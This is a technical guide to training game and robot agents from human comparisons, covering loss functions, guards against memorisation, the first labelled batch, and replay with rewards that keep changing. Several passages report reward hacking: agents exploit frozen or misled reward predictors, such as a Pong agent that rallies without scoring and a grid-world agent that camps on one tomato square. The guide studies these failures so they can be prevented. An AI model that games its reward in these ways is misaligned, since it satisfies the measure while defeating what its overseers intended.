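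Ibarz and colleagues tried several ways to improve the Atari network, none of which is worth adding to a first build. Reusing layers from a network trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games. Learning from unlabelled images of play as well as the labelled clips made little difference to the number of comparisons needed and made training less stable. Sharing weights between the predictor and the policy also destabilised training.

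### Preventing memorisation

With so many weights and so few comparisons, the network can memorise the answers without learning what the labeller wants. The sample log in imitation's tutorial contains a tiny example. After training on one comparison, the predictor has an accuracy of 100% and a loss of 0.36. The log also shows what the loss would be if the program used the game's true score as the reward: 0.693, which means that the two clips had equal scores. The stored answer can't have been a tie, because a tie's loss is never below 0.69. The synthetic labeller had evidently picked a side arbitrarily, and the network learned the arbitrary choice. With 15 comparisons, the accuracy was 47% and the loss 0.70, about what guessing would give. (The tutorial trains for only a few steps to save time, so these numbers say nothing about the library's performance in real use.)

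To detect memorisation, the builder keeps some comparisons out of training and checks the predictor's loss on them. Both Atari studies held out a fraction of 1/e, or about 37%, which is 184 out of 500 comparisons. This fraction probably comes from the way Christiano and colleagues trained their ensemble. For each predictor, they drew as many comparisons as they had, at random and with replacement, so some came up more than once and about 1/e were never drawn. The undrawn comparisons can then serve as the held-out set.

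If the loss on the held-out comparisons is much higher than the training loss, the network is memorising. To counter this, the program in these studies automatically adjusts L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. It strengthens the penalty when the held-out loss is more than 1.5 times the training loss and weakens it when the held-out loss is less than 1.1 times the training loss. Ibarz and colleagues started with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 and changed it by 0.1% at each training step, so doubling it takes about 700 steps.

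Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, which prevents the network from relying on any one of them. Batch normalisation keeps those values on a steady scale. Ibarz and colleagues also added random noise to the images, with an amplitude of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so that the network couldn't recognise a clip by its exact pixels. Finally, they added a penalty on the squares of the predicted rewards. This keeps the outputs small and settles the arbitrary constant, because the predictor is now penalised for adding the same amount to every step.

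| Measure | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues | Rahtz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive L2 penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dropout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | Yes | Available but not used |
| Noise on the images | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Penalty on squared rewards | Not reported | Yes | No |
| 10% random-answer allowance | Yes | Yes | No |
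| Several predictors averaged | Yes, usually three | No | No |

Rahtz used only dropout to prevent memorisation and still succeeded with the moving dot, Pong and Enduro. He left out the allowance for random answers because he couldn't see how to make it affect training. The formula P′ = 0.9P + 0.05 affects training if the program applies it before taking the logarithm.

His results show that a small project can work without most of these measures, but he didn't run the same tasks with them for comparison. His tasks may also have been easy. He gave Enduro a time limit so that the weather never changed, and he suspected that his comparisons covered nearly every position the car could occupy on the road. If so, a network could do well by memorising which positions were good. A reasonable first build uses dropout and a held-out set to check for memorisation, and adds the L2 penalty if the held-out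 loss starts to rise. The random-answer allowance takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it out when a person does the labelling.

### Would scores work better than comparisons?

A score seems to contain more information than a comparison, because it measures how good a clip is, not only which of two is better. Christiano and colleagues tested this by training the predictor to output rewards that added up to each clip's true total reward. The loss was the squared error between the predicted and true totals.

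On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards vary so much in size. Squaring the error magnifies this variation. Predicting 90 for a clip worth 100 gives a squared error of 100, while predicting 0 for a clip worth 1 gives a squared error of only 1. Clips with large totals therefore dominate the training even if the predictor has them nearly right, whereas a comparison limits how much any one clip can affect it.

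In the Atari games, rewards were clipped to between −1 and +1, so the predictor mostly had to learn whether something good or bad had happened. Scores and comparisons gave noticeably different results from game to game, but neither was better overall.

This test favoured scores because a program supplied them without error. A person would have to choose between a 6 and a 7 for a clip and apply the same standard an hour later. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than scores, especially on the robot tasks. Since perfect scores had no clear advantage even in Atari, there is little reason to ask a labeller for imperfect ones and fit them this way.

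### Ratings and rankings in recent work

The Bradley-Terry loss is still in common use. *UBP2* (2026), a method for learning more from a limited number of comparisons, adds up the predicted reward over each clip and fits the answers just as the 2017 system did. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) takes scores that people give while watching the agent in real time and turns them into comparisons before fitting a predictor. It trains a separate predictor for each person, then combines their votes on pairs of clips to produce the training data for a final predictor.

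A labeller could also rank several clips at once. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model that can interpret images ranks groups of scenes from a simulated robot arm. The system can fit these rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which is identical to Bradley-Terry for two clips and extends it to longer lists. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, starting with the best of all the clips, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three clips have totals of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, the first comes top with a probability of 0.60 and the second then beats the third with a probability of 0.67. The probability of the whole ranking is 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40, and the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. One ranking of three clips gives the order of three pairs, but a person would have to watch and remember all three clips to produce it.

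With ratings, unlike scores, the labeller only sorts clips into a few ordered classes, such as bad, neutral and good. One advantage over comparisons is that the labeller can mark two clips as bad instead of just calling them a tie. This is useful early in training, when both clips in a pair are often terrible.

An earlier rating method divides the range of possible total rewards into one band for each rating class and pushes each clip's predicted total towards the middle of its band. The builder has to choose the band boundaries and other settings. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tunes eight of these, including the boundaries, the dropout rate and the number of layers, and reports more consistent performance across different numbers of classes.

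*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that avoids the boundaries. R4 takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their predicted total rewards and compares these ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the errors are 1, 0 and 1, and the mean squared error is 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses an approximation that changes smoothly with the predicted rewards.

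Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks against the earlier rating method and three methods that use comparisons. With the same number of simulated answers, R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods in three tasks and reached significantly higher final scores in four tasks. It also used half as many clips as the comparison methods, since each comparison requires two. But R4 also had its own schedule for requesting answers and its own way of choosing clips, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement. The ratings also came from the true score, so they lacked the inconsistency that makes human ratings unreliable.

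The researchers ran a smaller test with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings for one or both of two robot tasks. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. R4 still learned faster and scored higher than the earlier rating method on both tasks, and the participants reported a low workload. Nobody labelled comparisons, so the test can't show whether ratings or comparisons make better use of a person's time.

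R4 also does not fix the size of the rewards. Its loss depends on the order of the clips, so rewards of 11 and 100 can again give the same loss, and the output still needs normalising. Comparisons remain the safer choice for Pong or CartPole because they have been tested with human labellers on Atari, while the recent rating results come from simulated robots.

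## Collecting comparisons before the agent trains

The first batch of comparisons keeps the agent from practising on an untrained predictor's arbitrary rewards.

### The danger of an untrained predictor

An untrained predictor gives the same image the same reward every time, so its rewards don't average out as noise would. For example, it might consistently give more reward when the paddle is at the top of the screen. These differences are small at first, but normalisation scales them up to the same standard deviation as a trained predictor's rewards. The agent would then learn to keep its paddle at the top.

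Christiano and colleagues don't explain why such a habit could be permanent, but one likely reason is that the agent stops trying other actions. If the probability of moving the paddle down falls to 1 in 10,000, the agent makes that move about once every 11 minutes of play. Even a better predictor can reinforce only the moves the agent makes, so it would rarely reward a downward move. The labeller can't help much either, because nearly every clip shows a paddle at the top of the screen.

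The initial comparisons only have to point the agent in roughly the right direction, because later ones can correct it.

### How many comparisons, and how much training

| Set-up | Initial comparisons | Total | Share | Predictor training before the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 500 | 5,500 | 9% | 200 passes |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 175 | 700 | 25% | Not reported |
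| Ibarz and colleagues, full schedule | 500 | 6,800 | 7% | 50,000 batches |
| Ibarz and colleagues, smallest schedule | 83 | 1,133 | 7% | 50,000 batches |
| RL-Teacher's example command | 175 | Not given | Unknown | Not reported |

OpenAI doesn't give a total for the RL-Teacher example, but 175 is exactly a quarter of the 700 comparisons in the 2017 robot experiments, so the number probably comes from there.

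The 2018 Atari study trained its predictor for much longer than the 2017 study did. It used 50,000 batches of 16 comparisons, or 800,000 presentations in total. With 500 comparisons, that is at least 1,600 passes through the data, eight times as many as in 2017. This repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the builder needs held-out comparisons from the first fit.

Neither study varied the size of the first batch on its own. Ibarz and colleagues' smaller schedules reduced the initial and later comparisons by the same factor. They found that Pong needed very little synthetic feedback, but when people did the labelling, performance improved significantly with more comparisons. The first batch should therefore probably be larger when people label it than when a synthetic labeller does.

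Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from comparisons. They kept the total number of comparisons fixed and either halved or doubled the first batch. Over ten runs per task, neither change brought a big gain in most tasks. The later comparisons changed too, since a schedule with a larger first batch then included fewer comparisons as training went on. The tasks also used simulated robots and an error-free synthetic labeller, and the agents had explored before the first comparisons. Even so, the result suggests that the exact size of the first batch isn't worth much tuning.

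### An Enduro run, hour by hour

In Rahtz's Enduro project, teaching the car to stay level with the traffic took about two and a half hours on an 8-core computer with a graphics card.

| Time | Labeller | Reward predictor | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 1:00 | Compares 500 pairs of clips | Waits | Drives at random |
| 1:00 to 1:30 | Is free | Makes 200 passes through the comparisons | Waits |
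| 1:30 to 2:30 | Compares clips of the agent's new driving | Keeps training | Learns from the predicted reward |

Rahtz spent about seven seconds on each initial comparison and had finished half of his two hours of labelling before the agent learned anything. Christiano and colleagues' contractors averaged three to five seconds, so 500 comparisons would take them 25 to 42 minutes. At either speed, the first batch takes a large share of the labeller's time in a short project.

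Training another agent is much faster, because Rahtz's program can load the saved comparisons and make 10 passes through them instead of 200. The whole run then takes about half an hour. The program can also collect the initial comparisons, train the predictor and train the agent as separate jobs, so a crash in one doesn't lose the work done in the others.

The first few agents often fail because of bugs unrelated to the labels, so a builder should save every comparison to disk, along with both clips, so they can be reused. The saved clips remain usable only if the predictor's input stays the same, so the builder should settle the score mask, the image size and the clip length before labelling 500 pairs.

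### What random play leaves out

Collecting more initial comparisons eventually stops helping, because an agent that plays at random keeps producing the same kinds of clip. Suppose that 40% of random Pong clips show the agent losing a point and one in 10,000 shows it winning a long rally. In 500 comparisons, the labeller watches 1,000 clips, and about 400 of them show a lost point. The chance that at least one shows the agent winning a long rally is only about 10%. Another 500 comparisons would add about 400 more clips of lost points but raise that chance only to about 18%.

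Random play is also hard to judge because a random policy behaves incoherently, as Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in their paper on PEBBLE, a method for training simulated robots with fewer comparisons. A labeller who compares two robots twitching on the floor may have no real preference.

Comparisons collected before the agent trains are more useful in some games than in others. In CartPole, every episode starts with the pole nearly upright and random pushes soon knock it over, so the labeller sees both good and bad clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never reaches a reward. To get better clips for the first batch, researchers have recorded a person playing the task, let the agent explore without a reward, or started from an agent that already imitates people.

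### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues used the recordings from their expert game tester both to train the agent and to create extra comparisons. Their procedure had eight steps:

1. The tester records several episodes. The recordings come to about 20 minutes for Pong, 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 minutes for Qbert.
2. The agent learns to imitate the recordings for 20,000 batches. Training pushes the estimated value of the tester's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The untrained predictor's small random rewards also enter the calculation, but here they only add some noise.
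3. The agent plays the game, and the program cuts 500 random pairs of clips from its play.
4. The labeller compares the 500 pairs.
5. Optionally, the program creates 1,000 more comparisons without asking anyone. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 3 with a random clip from the recordings and stores the recorded clip as the better one.
6. The reward predictor trains on all these comparisons for 50,000 batches.
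7. The agent trains on the recordings again, this time for 60,000 batches. Deep Q-learning needs a reward for each recorded step, and the predictor can now supply a meaningful one.
8. The agent starts learning from its own play. It trains for 100,000 steps at a time, and the labeller compares clips from the new play.

The recordings helped most in games that are hard to explore. In Qbert, agents trained with recordings and 1,133 comparisons did better than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, improved the results significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

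The automatic comparisons improved scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but made no significant difference in most games. They mattered most in Private Eye, where learning from comparisons without the automatic ones greatly lowered the scores of an agent that had started by imitating the tester.

Demonstrations can lower the agent's scores if the demonstrator plays badly. The tester averaged only 38 points in Breakout and never sent the ball through a gap to the space behind the wall, where it can bounce and break many blocks. The automatic comparisons still ranked the tester's weaker play above the agent's, and scores fell. An automatic comparison can be wrong even if the demonstrator is an expert, because a recorded clip in which nothing happens is still ranked above a clip in which the agent scores.

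In Enduro, the recordings lowered the agent's scores even without automatic comparisons. The tester averaged 641 points, while agents with no recordings reached about 1,600. Agents with recordings and automatic comparisons reached about 1,200. The recordings stay in the agent's memory throughout training, so it keeps learning to imitate the tester's moves. Ibarz and colleagues found that phasing out the imitation improved scores in Enduro but lowered them in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent depends on the recordings. In Pong, recordings made no significant difference, so a first build can omit them.

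### Exploring without a reward

PEBBLE needs no demonstrator. Before the first comparison, the agent practises reaching situations that it hasn't been in before. The reward for being in state s is

r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where sₖ is the k-th closest state to s among all those the agent has visited, and ‖s − sₖ‖ is the distance between them. For the moving dot, a state could simply be the dot's position. If the k-th closest earlier position is 0.01 away, the reward is ln 0.01 = −4.6. If it is 0.2 away, the reward is −1.6. The dot therefore earns more by moving to parts of the square where it has rarely been. Once it has visited them often, the distances there shrink and the reward falls.

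In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues let each agent explore like this for 10,000 steps, or roughly ten episodes of the walking tasks, then cut clips from this exploration for the first comparisons. An exploring robot tries many positions and movements, so the labeller has more varied clips to compare.

They tested PEBBLE with and without exploration on a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk, using 1,400 synthetic comparisons and ten runs of each version. The agent learned faster and reached a higher final score with exploration. Both versions included PEBBLE's other main technique, which recalculates the rewards of old experience whenever the predictor changes. Adding exploration to the researchers' own version of the 2017 method also improved its results on two walking tasks.

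Using PEBBLE, researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 human comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. PEBBLE differs from the 2017 method in several ways, and the PEBBLE researchers did the labelling themselves, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to exploration.

Recent work has kept this phase. *LEMUR* and *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) use the same reward for exploration. *PB2* (2025) has several policies explore and takes clips from all of them. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also includes a warm-up phase but warns that the agent may do undesirable things before it has received any feedback. That would be a problem for a real robot but is harmless in a game.

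Other recent methods can start without a first batch. *UBP2* begins with no recorded play and no pretrained predictor, and uses the agent's uncertainty to direct exploration. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several methods after removing their initial set of labelled comparisons. Its own method still did best, but the ranking doesn't show how much each method lost without the set. For a simple build, an hour of labelling is easier than implementing either method.

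Exploration fails if the agent never reaches the event the labeller wants to reward. Moving into new positions helps a robot learn to walk, because walking consists of such movements. But in a game where scoring takes a long and exact sequence of moves, the agent can try thousands of new positions without scoring, so the labeller has no successful clip to prefer.

Screen images cause another difficulty, because the formula needs a sensible measure of distance. In Pong, the paddle covers several times as many pixels as the ball, so comparing raw pixels makes moving the paddle count as a bigger change than moving the ball. In Enduro, changes in the weather would count as new situations even if the car stayed in the same place. The B-Pref benchmark leaves out images and rare rewards because they cause extra problems of this kind. PEBBLE's results therefore provide little evidence about Atari,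 although its exploration should be easy to try on the moving dot.

### Starting from an agent that imitates people

Some games have large collections of recorded human play. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used 9,875 hours of recordings from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for the Xbox. The agent's task was to run from a starting point to one of three launch pads, which takes a good player about ten seconds. Random play never reached a pad. An agent that imitated the recordings reached a pad in 56% of attempts, and further training on 300 successful runs raised this to 89%.

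This agent gave the researchers useful clips from the start. They used a program to compare complete runs and pick those that ended at one chosen pad. The reward predictor reused the agent's network, which could already process the game's images. With only about 100 comparisons, it correctly predicted more than 90% of the program's choices on runs it hadn't trained on. Predictors that used random image features instead were less accurate at every number of comparisons.

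One person can't record 9,875 hours of play, but may not need to. Jelley and colleagues trained an agent on only the 300 successful runs, which is roughly an hour of play at about ten seconds per run. The agent still reached a pad in about 80% of attempts, though it used the three pads less evenly.

Imitating a narrow set of recordings can also remove behaviour that the labeller later wants. The researchers easily trained the agent to choose the left pad, but when they rewarded the right pad, it succeeded in only about 40% of attempts after a day of training. The starting points on the right were the cause. Half of all attempts began there, but these produced only 1% of the imitating agent's successful runs to the right pad. When it started on the right, the agent almost never did what the predictor would have rewarded.

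Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding a step before reinforcement learning. They used the reward predictor to score the agent's recorded runs, then trained the agent to imitate the top 20%. After this step, the agent learned to reach the right pad reliably within the same training budget. The fix needs at least a few good runs to imitate, so the builder should check that the starting agent sometimes produces the desired behaviour from every starting position.

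### Setting the first batch and deciding when to stop

None of these studies tests a rule for ending the first batch. The following procedure is a reasonable one for a small project:

1. Watch ten minutes of the untrained agent's play, which is about 350 clips' worth. If the important event never happens, it probably appears in fewer than 1% of clips, and 500 comparisons would contain fewer than ten examples. In that case, record a good episode or let the agent explore first. Random play should be enough for Pong, CartPole and the moving dot.

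2. Set an upper limit. The published amounts suggest 500 comparisons for a game with screen images and 175 for CartPole or the dot.

3. Choose the pairs at random. The disagreement between several predictors means nothing until they have had some training.

4. Label 200 pairs, or 100 for CartPole. Fit one predictor to all of these comparisons and another to a random half of them.

5. Label a new block of 100 pairs, or 50 for CartPole. Before adding the block to the training data, count how many of its answers each predictor gets right, leaving out ties.

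6. If the predictor with more data is clearly more accurate, add the new block, fit both predictors again and repeat step 5. If the two are about equal and both do much better than guessing, stop labelling, fit the predictor to everything and start the agent.

For example, if a predictor fitted to 100 comparisons gets 70 of 100 new answers right and one fitted to 200 gets 82, doubling the data helped and another block is worth labelling. If the scores are 80 and 82, another block isn't worth labelling. At 80% accuracy, a test on 100 answers has a standard error of four percentage points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. A test on 50 answers is even noisier. We also can't expect the predictor to reach 100%, because people make mistakes in 5 to 10% of their answers.

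Once accuracy has levelled off, more comparisons of the current agent's play would improve the predictor little. The predictor may still be unreliable across the game as a whole, so the next comparisons should come from an agent that has started to learn. If accuracy is still close to 50% at the upper limit, the agent shouldn't start training. The cause could be a bug, inconsistent answers or clips that are too confusing to judge, and labelling more of the same clips is unlikely to fix any of these.

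## Training the agent on a reward that keeps changing

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the same move in the same situation always earns the same reward. This is no longer true when the reward comes from a predictor that is still learning.

### Why the agent and the predictor drift apart

A Pong predictor trained only on random play has learned little except that missing the ball is bad. Once the agent can return the ball, it plays long rallies and, later, hits shots that beat the opponent. Few of these moments appeared in the labelled clips, so the rewards the predictor gives them are largely untested. This mismatch between the situations the predictor was trained on and the ones the agent uses it for is called distribution shift.

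Training the agent makes the predictor's errors matter more, because the agent moves towards whatever behaviour has the highest predicted reward, including behaviour that the predictor overrates. If a predictor rates 100 equally good behaviours with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the average error is about zero, but the highest rating is typically about 2.5 too high, and the agent learns the behaviour with that rating. A predictor can therefore be accurate about recorded play but badly wrong about what the agent ends up doing.

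Each predictor update also makes some of the agent's learning out of date, because most algorithms keep an estimate of the discounted future reward from each situation. If a rally earns 0.05 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the estimate settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. If new comparisons then lower the reward to −0.05, the correct estimate becomes −5, but the agent's network still outputs about 5. The agent keeps rallying until further training corrects the estimate.

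### What happens when the comparisons stop

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens if all the comparisons come at the beginning. On Atari, they gathered 5,000 synthetic comparisons before training and none afterwards. The results were poor. A shortage of labels can't explain this, because 5,000 is ten times their usual first batch and nearly as many as in their full schedule. In Pong, this test sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any.

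The endless rallies make sense given what the predictor had learned. If a miss earns −1 and everything else, including winning a point, earns 0, an agent that rallies forever gets the highest possible total, 0. The researchers ran each version of the Atari test only three times, so we can't tell how often this failure would occur. But the cause they give, that the agent's play moves away from the play in the comparisons, applies to any game in which random play looks different from good play.

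A predictor can fail even if its comparisons cover a whole successful run. Ibarz and colleagues took the predictor from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a changing predictor, even though its predictor was already trained when it started. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

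The finished predictor learned from clips of one agent. A new agent starts from different random weights and makes different mistakes, so it can reach situations that never appeared in those clips, where the predictor may reward bad behaviour. In the original run, the labeller could have rejected that behaviour once it became common, but a frozen predictor is no longer corrected. A saved predictor may therefore not work for the next agent, and training a new agent on it is a useful way to check.

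Part of the problem is timing. Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and found that they generally agreed better over the longer stretches. Suppose the predictor starts giving reward a second before the player picks up a key. Over a long stretch of normal play this hardly matters, because the player then picks up the key. But an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by walking up to the key and backing away, without ever picking it up.

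This can happen because the labeller judges whole clips while the agent learns from the predicted reward at each step. *PAWS* (2026) presents a method that narrows this gap. The method first learns from the comparisons how much better or worse each action is than the alternatives. It then adds up these values over a clip and uses the total to set how strongly the policy learns from the whole clip. However, it works from comparisons that someone has already collected, so new behaviour still needs to be checked.

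### When fresh comparisons aren't enough

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward predictors. When the comparisons continued, the true score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes. They conclude that continued feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports less encouraging results from testing the ordinary loop in environments chosen because they make reward hacking easy. The true score fell after new comparisons came in, recovered in later rounds and fell again. In one environment, a small grid world, the agent should visit every square that contains a tomato, but after 1,800 comparisons it stayed on a single tomato square.

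The comparisons had misled the predictor. In many of the pairs, the better clip was the one in which the agent spent more time on tomato squares. A reward for standing on any tomato square explains all of those answers, and the easiest way for the agent to collect it is to stay put. To correct this, the predictor needs pairs in which the agent stands still on a tomato in one clip and moves between several in the other. Such pairs become common only after the agent has adopted the bad behaviour, which may be why the score went up and down instead of improving steadily.

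The result shows that the number of comparisons is a poor guide to whether the reward is right, although these environments are unusually hard and a Pong agent may not behave the same way. The paper's own method, which uses comparisons to repair an existing reward function, didn't show the same fault.

Hand-written rewards can also be hacked. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged robot could earn the maximum score from the benchmark's standard reward while walking on one leg. They used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk on both. The researchers did the labelling themselves and judged the result from video, so this is a demonstration, not a measurement. Still, a person would immediately notice this kind of fault, which a reward formula can fail to penalize.

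### Learning only from current play

Christiano and colleagues expected the changing reward to cause trouble, so they chose algorithms that learn from the latest play and then discard it. Such algorithms are called on-policy. For Atari they used A2C, an actor-critic method in which one output of the network (the actor) picks the moves and another (the critic) estimates future reward. One update goes as follows:

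1. Sixteen copies of the game each run for five steps under the current policy, which gives 80 steps of experience.
2. The current reward predictor assigns a reward to each step.
3. The critic estimates the discounted reward that will follow after the fifth step.
4. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. It also corrects the critic.
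5. The program deletes the 80 steps and the games continue.

The program keeps no old experience, so rewards from an old predictor can't enter the next update. The builder therefore doesn't need extra code to handle a change in the predictor.

The critic still takes time to adjust to a changed reward. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, the five new rewards make up only about 5% of the estimated total in step 3, and the rest comes from the critic. After a large change in the predictor, the agent therefore learns partly from the old reward until the critic has adjusted.

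For the simulated robots, the 2017 team used TRPO, another on-policy method, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Its successor, PPO, is also meant to keep updates small but is simpler to program, and it usually trains on each batch of play several times before discarding it.

All three have the disadvantage of needing a lot of play. This takes little time in a small, fast game, but it would matter on a real robot. An agent that needs more play to improve can also need more labelling, if the builder asks for comparisons at regular intervals until the agent is good enough.

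### Recomputing the reward of stored play

Deep Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from play produced by earlier versions of the policy. It keeps past steps in a replay memory and repeatedly draws random batches from it. In Ibarz and colleagues' set-up, the memory held a million steps of the agent's own play, and the algorithm learned from a batch of 32 after every four new steps. It therefore used each stored step about eight times on average, while A2C uses each step once.

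If the memory also stored the rewards, they would soon be inconsistent. The predictor changed every 100,000 steps, so a full memory would contain rewards from about ten predictors. Suppose an early predictor gave 0.10 for returning the ball, then the labeller rejected some endless rallies, and a later predictor gave −0.02. If half the stored examples of returning the ball still had the old reward, the agent would learn from an average of 0.04 and continue to rally, even though the current predictor gives a negative reward for it.

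There are two ways to prevent this:

- Store no rewards at all. Ibarz and colleagues kept only the observation, the action, the discount and the next observation. Whenever the algorithm drew a batch, the current predictor calculated its rewards.
- Store the rewards but replace all of them after each predictor update. PEBBLE does this, and so does *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), which trains a deep Q-learning agent to control traffic using comparisons from an AI model.

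The two methods can require similar amounts of computation. In a run of 50 million steps, the first method calculates at least 400 million rewards (12.5 million batches of 32). The second calculates up to 500 million if it replaces a million stored rewards after each of 500 predictor updates. It needs less computation if the predictor changes less often or the memory is smaller. In CartPole, with 50,000 stored steps and 20 updates, it calculates only a million rewards. The first method is harder to get wrong because it stores no rewards that the builder might forget to replace.

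Neither method updates everything. Ibarz and colleagues gave priority to stored steps where the agent's estimate of future reward had been most wrong, drawing them more often. The program calculated this priority only when it stored or drew a step, so a step it hadn't drawn for a while could have a priority based on an old predictor. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) explains that when conditions or rewards change, old experience can mislead both the learning and the choice of what to learn from. Its method for setting priorities improved performance by about 12% over earlier replay methods on four simulated robot tasks. The tests didn't use rewards learned from comparisons, so a first build can draw stored steps at random.

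The best direct evidence for recomputing rewards comes from PEBBLE, which trained agents with and without replacing the stored rewards in the four-legged walking test described earlier. Replacing them improved performance significantly. This was one task, but the reasoning applies to any replay memory, and the only advantage of not replacing the rewards is that it saves some computation.

### How much the algorithm matters

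Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores with those of the 2017 study. The agents in this table had no demonstrations:

| Game | Deep Q-learning, 6,800 comparisons | Actor-critic, 5,500 comparisons | Deep Q-learning, 3,400 comparisons | Actor-critic, 3,300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
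| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |

The two columns on the right are the fairer comparison because their numbers of labels are almost equal. The large gaps in Enduro and BeamRider remain, so they don't come from the extra labels. In Qbert the order reverses, and deep Q-learning does worse with twice as many comparisons, which suggests that the difference in Qbert is mostly chance.

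We can learn little about the comparisons from the score of zero in Enduro. Random driving almost never passes a car, so the algorithm used by Christiano and colleagues has trouble learning even from the game's own score, which the synthetic answers are based on. Deep Q-learning can learn the game from its score and could also learn it from synthetic comparisons.

In Seaquest, by contrast, a better algorithm probably wouldn't have helped much. Both methods scored around 1,000. With demonstrations, deep Q-learning reached 12,400 when it trained on the true score but only 500 when it trained on a learned reward. The agent could learn the game, so the learned reward must have been the main obstacle.

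Besides the agent's algorithm, the two studies differed in how many predictors they used and how they chose pairs. The 2017 system also trained its predictors continuously, while the 2018 system held its predictor fixed for 100,000 steps at a time. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gaps.

Lee and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in the B-Pref benchmark, testing PEBBLE, which learns from a replay memory, against an on-policy version built on PPO. They gave both the same exploration phase, method of choosing clips and simulated labellers, and tuned each one separately for every task. PEBBLE did better in most cases, with the largest gains on robot-arm tasks. Both often did poorly when the labeller gave wrong answers.

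Off-policy learning is still the usual choice for simulated robots, and Kharyal and colleagues used PEBBLE's version of it in 2026. But PEBBLE's algorithm, soft actor-critic, was designed for continuous controls such as the force at a joint, and these results don't carry over directly to games with a few joystick moves. For Pong or CartPole, PPO or A2C is a sensible place to start, since neither has stored rewards to replace and the extra play they need takes little compute. Deep Q-learning is worth the added work if the on-policy agent can't learn the game even from its true score.

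### Keeping the agent exploring

An agent normally tries fewer alternatives as it improves. This is what we want with a fixed reward, but when the reward changes, the agent may have already stopped trying the moves that later become better. Practising on an untrained predictor carries the same risk.

On-policy methods usually counter this with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

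H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible actions. If an agent chooses between up, down and staying still with equal probability, the entropy is ln 3 = 1.10. If it picks one move 98% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.11. The algorithm multiplies this number by a small coefficient and adds it to what the agent is trying to maximise.

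Christiano and colleagues used an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 for Atari, which was already a standard setting. For the robots, the bonus was the only setting of the learning algorithm, TRPO, that they had to change. TRPO usually relies on its limit on policy changes to maintain exploration, but they found that this can be inadequate when the reward is changing. They added a bonus of 0.01 on every robot task except one, where they used 0.001.

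Deep Q-learning instead explores by making a random move with a small probability. In Ibarz and colleagues' set-up, this probability fell from 10% to 1% over the first 100,000 steps and then stayed there. After the first of 500 rounds of training, the agent was therefore making only about one random move every seven seconds, though nearly all of the comparisons were still to come. The agent can still change its behaviour quickly, because it switches to a different move as soon as that move's estimate becomes the highest.

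Random moves and entropy bonuses don't direct the agent anywhere in particular. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, send it towards situations where the reward is uncertain. They train three predictors from different random starting weights and calculate

reward = mean of the predictions + β × standard deviation of the predictions

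If the three predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.24, so with β = 0.1 the agent receives a reward of about 0.52. The value of β shrinks throughout training, so the agent explores uncertain situations early and concentrates on the predicted reward later.

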